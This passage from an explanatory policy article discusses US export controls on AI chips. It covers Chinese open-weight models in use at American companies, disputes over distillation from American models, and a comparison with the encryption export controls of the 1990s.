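The senators wanted stricter controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, complained that Chinese developers were renting advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, accused Huang of "putting America's national security at risk" for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

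### Chinese models in American companies

A shortage of chips limits how many models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve, but it doesn't stop them from publishing a finished model's weights. Anyone can then download the weights for free and run the model on their own computers, so an American firm can use a Chinese model on American chips in an American data centre.

In a report published on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees found that Chinese models were already in wide use across the American economy, and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price and performance companies wanted (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing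 one of them could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so sales figures exclude most of this use.

The chairmen compared the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports their warning that removing the models could also take years. The press release announcing their findings, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its AI. Lutnick's argument for selling chips relies on the same kind of dependence, but of China on American technology. In August, while the committees were still questioning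 DoorDash, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for Americans.

There is disagreement over how the Chinese developers did so well with fewer chips. The chairmen say much of the apparent progress came from distilling American models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which gives the developer some of the benefit of the original training without the chips needed to repeat it. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

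Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several. If the official is right, good Chinese models show that controlling chips isn't enough, but they don't prove that the chip controls failed.

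### Did the controls buy time or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls cite the shortage of Chinese chips, the gap in quality and the smuggling, while opponents cite Huawei's sales. China was subsidising its chip industry by 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for data centres in 2019, so China would have had a chip programme without the American controls. But before 2022 Chinese internet companies mostly preferred Nvidia. The controls pushed those customers towards Huawei, which gained revenue and demanding users in addition to state money.

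Both readings can be true, because a restriction can hold a rival back for several years and still make it stronger afterwards. A stronger Huawei in 2035 is acceptable to someone who expects the next few years of AI to decide the contest, but not to someone who expects decades of ordinary commercial rivalry.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

- Sales in countries where buyers can choose freely. If Malaysian or Egyptian companies buy Ascend chips without subsidies, Huawei has become a real competitor. If it sells only where Nvidia can't, the controls have given it customers but not yet a competitive product.
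- Total computing power. The controls are buying time if China's share of the world's AI computing power is well below what it would have been otherwise, for instance below the trend before 2022.
- Progress in comparable industries. If Chinese companies have gained on foreign rivals just as fast in products that Washington never restricted, Beijing's industrial policy is a better explanation than the controls.
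- Chipmaking tools. Chinese factories that still need foreign machines to expand remain within reach of the controls. Advanced chips made in large numbers with Chinese machines would end most of that influence.

Beijing's intervention keeps the H20 and H200 decisions from serving as a natural experiment. When a licensed chip sells poorly, we can't tell whether Chinese companies no longer want American chips or their government won't let them buy them.

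### Comparison with the cryptography controls

The US government gave up most of its export controls on encryption in 2000 under pressure from industry and Congress. Few of the conditions that led to that decision apply to AI chips.

| Factor | Encryption in the late 1990s | AI chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign supply | 805 products from 35 countries | Mostly Chinese, less powerful and scarce |
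| Ease of evasion | Anyone could copy software and send it abroad | Smuggling and remote rental, both harder to do at scale |
| Other suppliers' governments | Each decided for itself how strict to be | Some important ones restrict chipmaking tools too |
| Lost sales | Companies feared losing a growing market | Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year |
| American industry | Largely united against the controls | Divided |
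| Customers' governments | Mostly welcomed strong encryption | Beijing discourages American chips |
| Congress | A House majority sponsored a bill to loosen the controls | Leading senators of both parties want them tighter |
| Courts | An appeals court treated source code as speech | No comparable ruling |

Congress may be the most important difference, because it now pushes for tighter rules instead of looser ones. Industry is divided. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has argued for strict controls, while Nvidia has argued against them.

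The argument for selling has hardly changed, though. Lutnick, like William Reinsch in the 1990s, preferred foreigners to use American products. Officials can also loosen the chip controls without a vote, as they did with encryption, so the H200 policy could widen or disappear whenever the president changes his mind.

Model weights resemble 1990s encryption much more closely than chips do, because anyone can copy them and foreign suppliers already give them away.
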